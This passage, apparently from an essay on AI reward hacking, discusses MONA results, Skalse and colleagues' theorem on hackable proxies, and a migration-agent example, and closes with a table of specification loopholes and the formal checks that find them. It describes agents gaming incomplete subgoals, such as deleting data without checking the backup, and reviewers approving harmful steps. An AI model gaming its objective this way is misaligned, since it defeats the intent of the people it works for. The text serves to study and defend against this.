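| MONA with approval from a trained classifier | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' data. The agent in the last row mostly failed to do anything useful, so its lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes its low score to too little optimisation. The result doesn't show how well a classifier would do with full training.

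MONA would not prevent an accidental loss of the backup either. A reviewer who sees that the agent verified the backup at step 2 may approve the deletion at step 4, unless they also see the current value of k.

### Why an incomplete objective is rarely safe to optimise

A list of subgoals is a proxy for the intent, a substitute that is easier to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Improving the score under such a proxy can make the true result worse.

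They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic scores a robot that cleans just the attic (true value 1) above one that cleans the other two rooms (true value 2). If the robot can choose any set of rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is safe. Although it ignores the kitchen, it never scores a worse choice above a better one.

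This safety is lost when the robot may also choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does or if one of the two objectives gives all policies the same value.

We can plot each policy as a point, with its proxy value on the horizontal axis and its true value on the vertical axis. An agent with memory can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies, which puts it somewhere on the line between their points. If three policies form a triangle, mixtures of them fill its interior. From any point inside the triangle, the agent can move slightly right and down, to a policy with a higher proxy value and a lower true value. The proxy is therefore safe only if all the points lie on one line that doesn't slope downwards.

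The same argument applies to yes-or-no specifications when training maximises the probability of satisfying them, because a coin toss averages probabilities in the same way. Suppose the backup disappears before the deletion in 10% of migrations. A quick agent deletes without checking k, while a careful one checks k and tries to make a new backup, which succeeds half the time.

| Agent | Meets every subgoal | Satisfies the intent |
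|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100% | 90% |
| Careful | 95% | 95% |

Training on the subgoals favours the quick agent, and the intent favours the careful one.

However, a yes-or-no specification can offer a guarantee that a reward usually cannot. If the specification entails the intent, a policy is at least as likely to satisfy the intent as the specification, so a policy that always satisfies the specification always satisfies the intent. When policies satisfy the specification less than 100% of the time, ranking them by specification can still conflict with ranking them by intent. For example, a policy that satisfies both in 70% of runs scores higher on the specification than one that satisfies the specification in 60% and the intent in 90%. The migration's four subgoals don't entail the intent, so they don't provide even this guarantee.

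The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since it also counts cases where a policy with a low proxy value happens to do well. They also prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't match the true ranking exactly. An engineer is therefore better off choosing among a few tested agents than training a new one on the same subgoals.

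### Which loopholes a formal check can find

| Loophole | Check that finds it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A later step undoes an earlier one | Entailment test | A goal that says what must be true at the end |
| A rule's condition never arises | Vacuity test | Only the rule and the possible runs |
| Permitted effects add up | Entailment test, or a monitor with a running total | A written limit on the total |
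| The backup disappears | Entailment test or plan check | A model in which verified backups can disappear |
| The agent makes an assumption false | Analysis of the agent's strategy | A model of how the agent can affect the assumption |
| False evidence makes a proposition true | Plan check | Separate propositions for the evidence and the fact |
| Nobody wrote the condition down | None | – |

The checks for the first three need little beyond correct formulas, but the next three require a better model of the world. For false evidence, the model could use v for "the verification command exits without an error" and a new letter g for "the backup can be restored". A plan checker that allows v to be true while g is false would find the run in which the agent deletes the old copy after an empty verification. During an actual run, the monitor would still need an independent way to measure g.

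An engineer can look for these weaknesses by dropping one assumption at a time, as with the premises of the earlier proof, and repeating the entailment test. For each run the test finds, the engineer can ask which people and programs, including the agent itself, could cause it.
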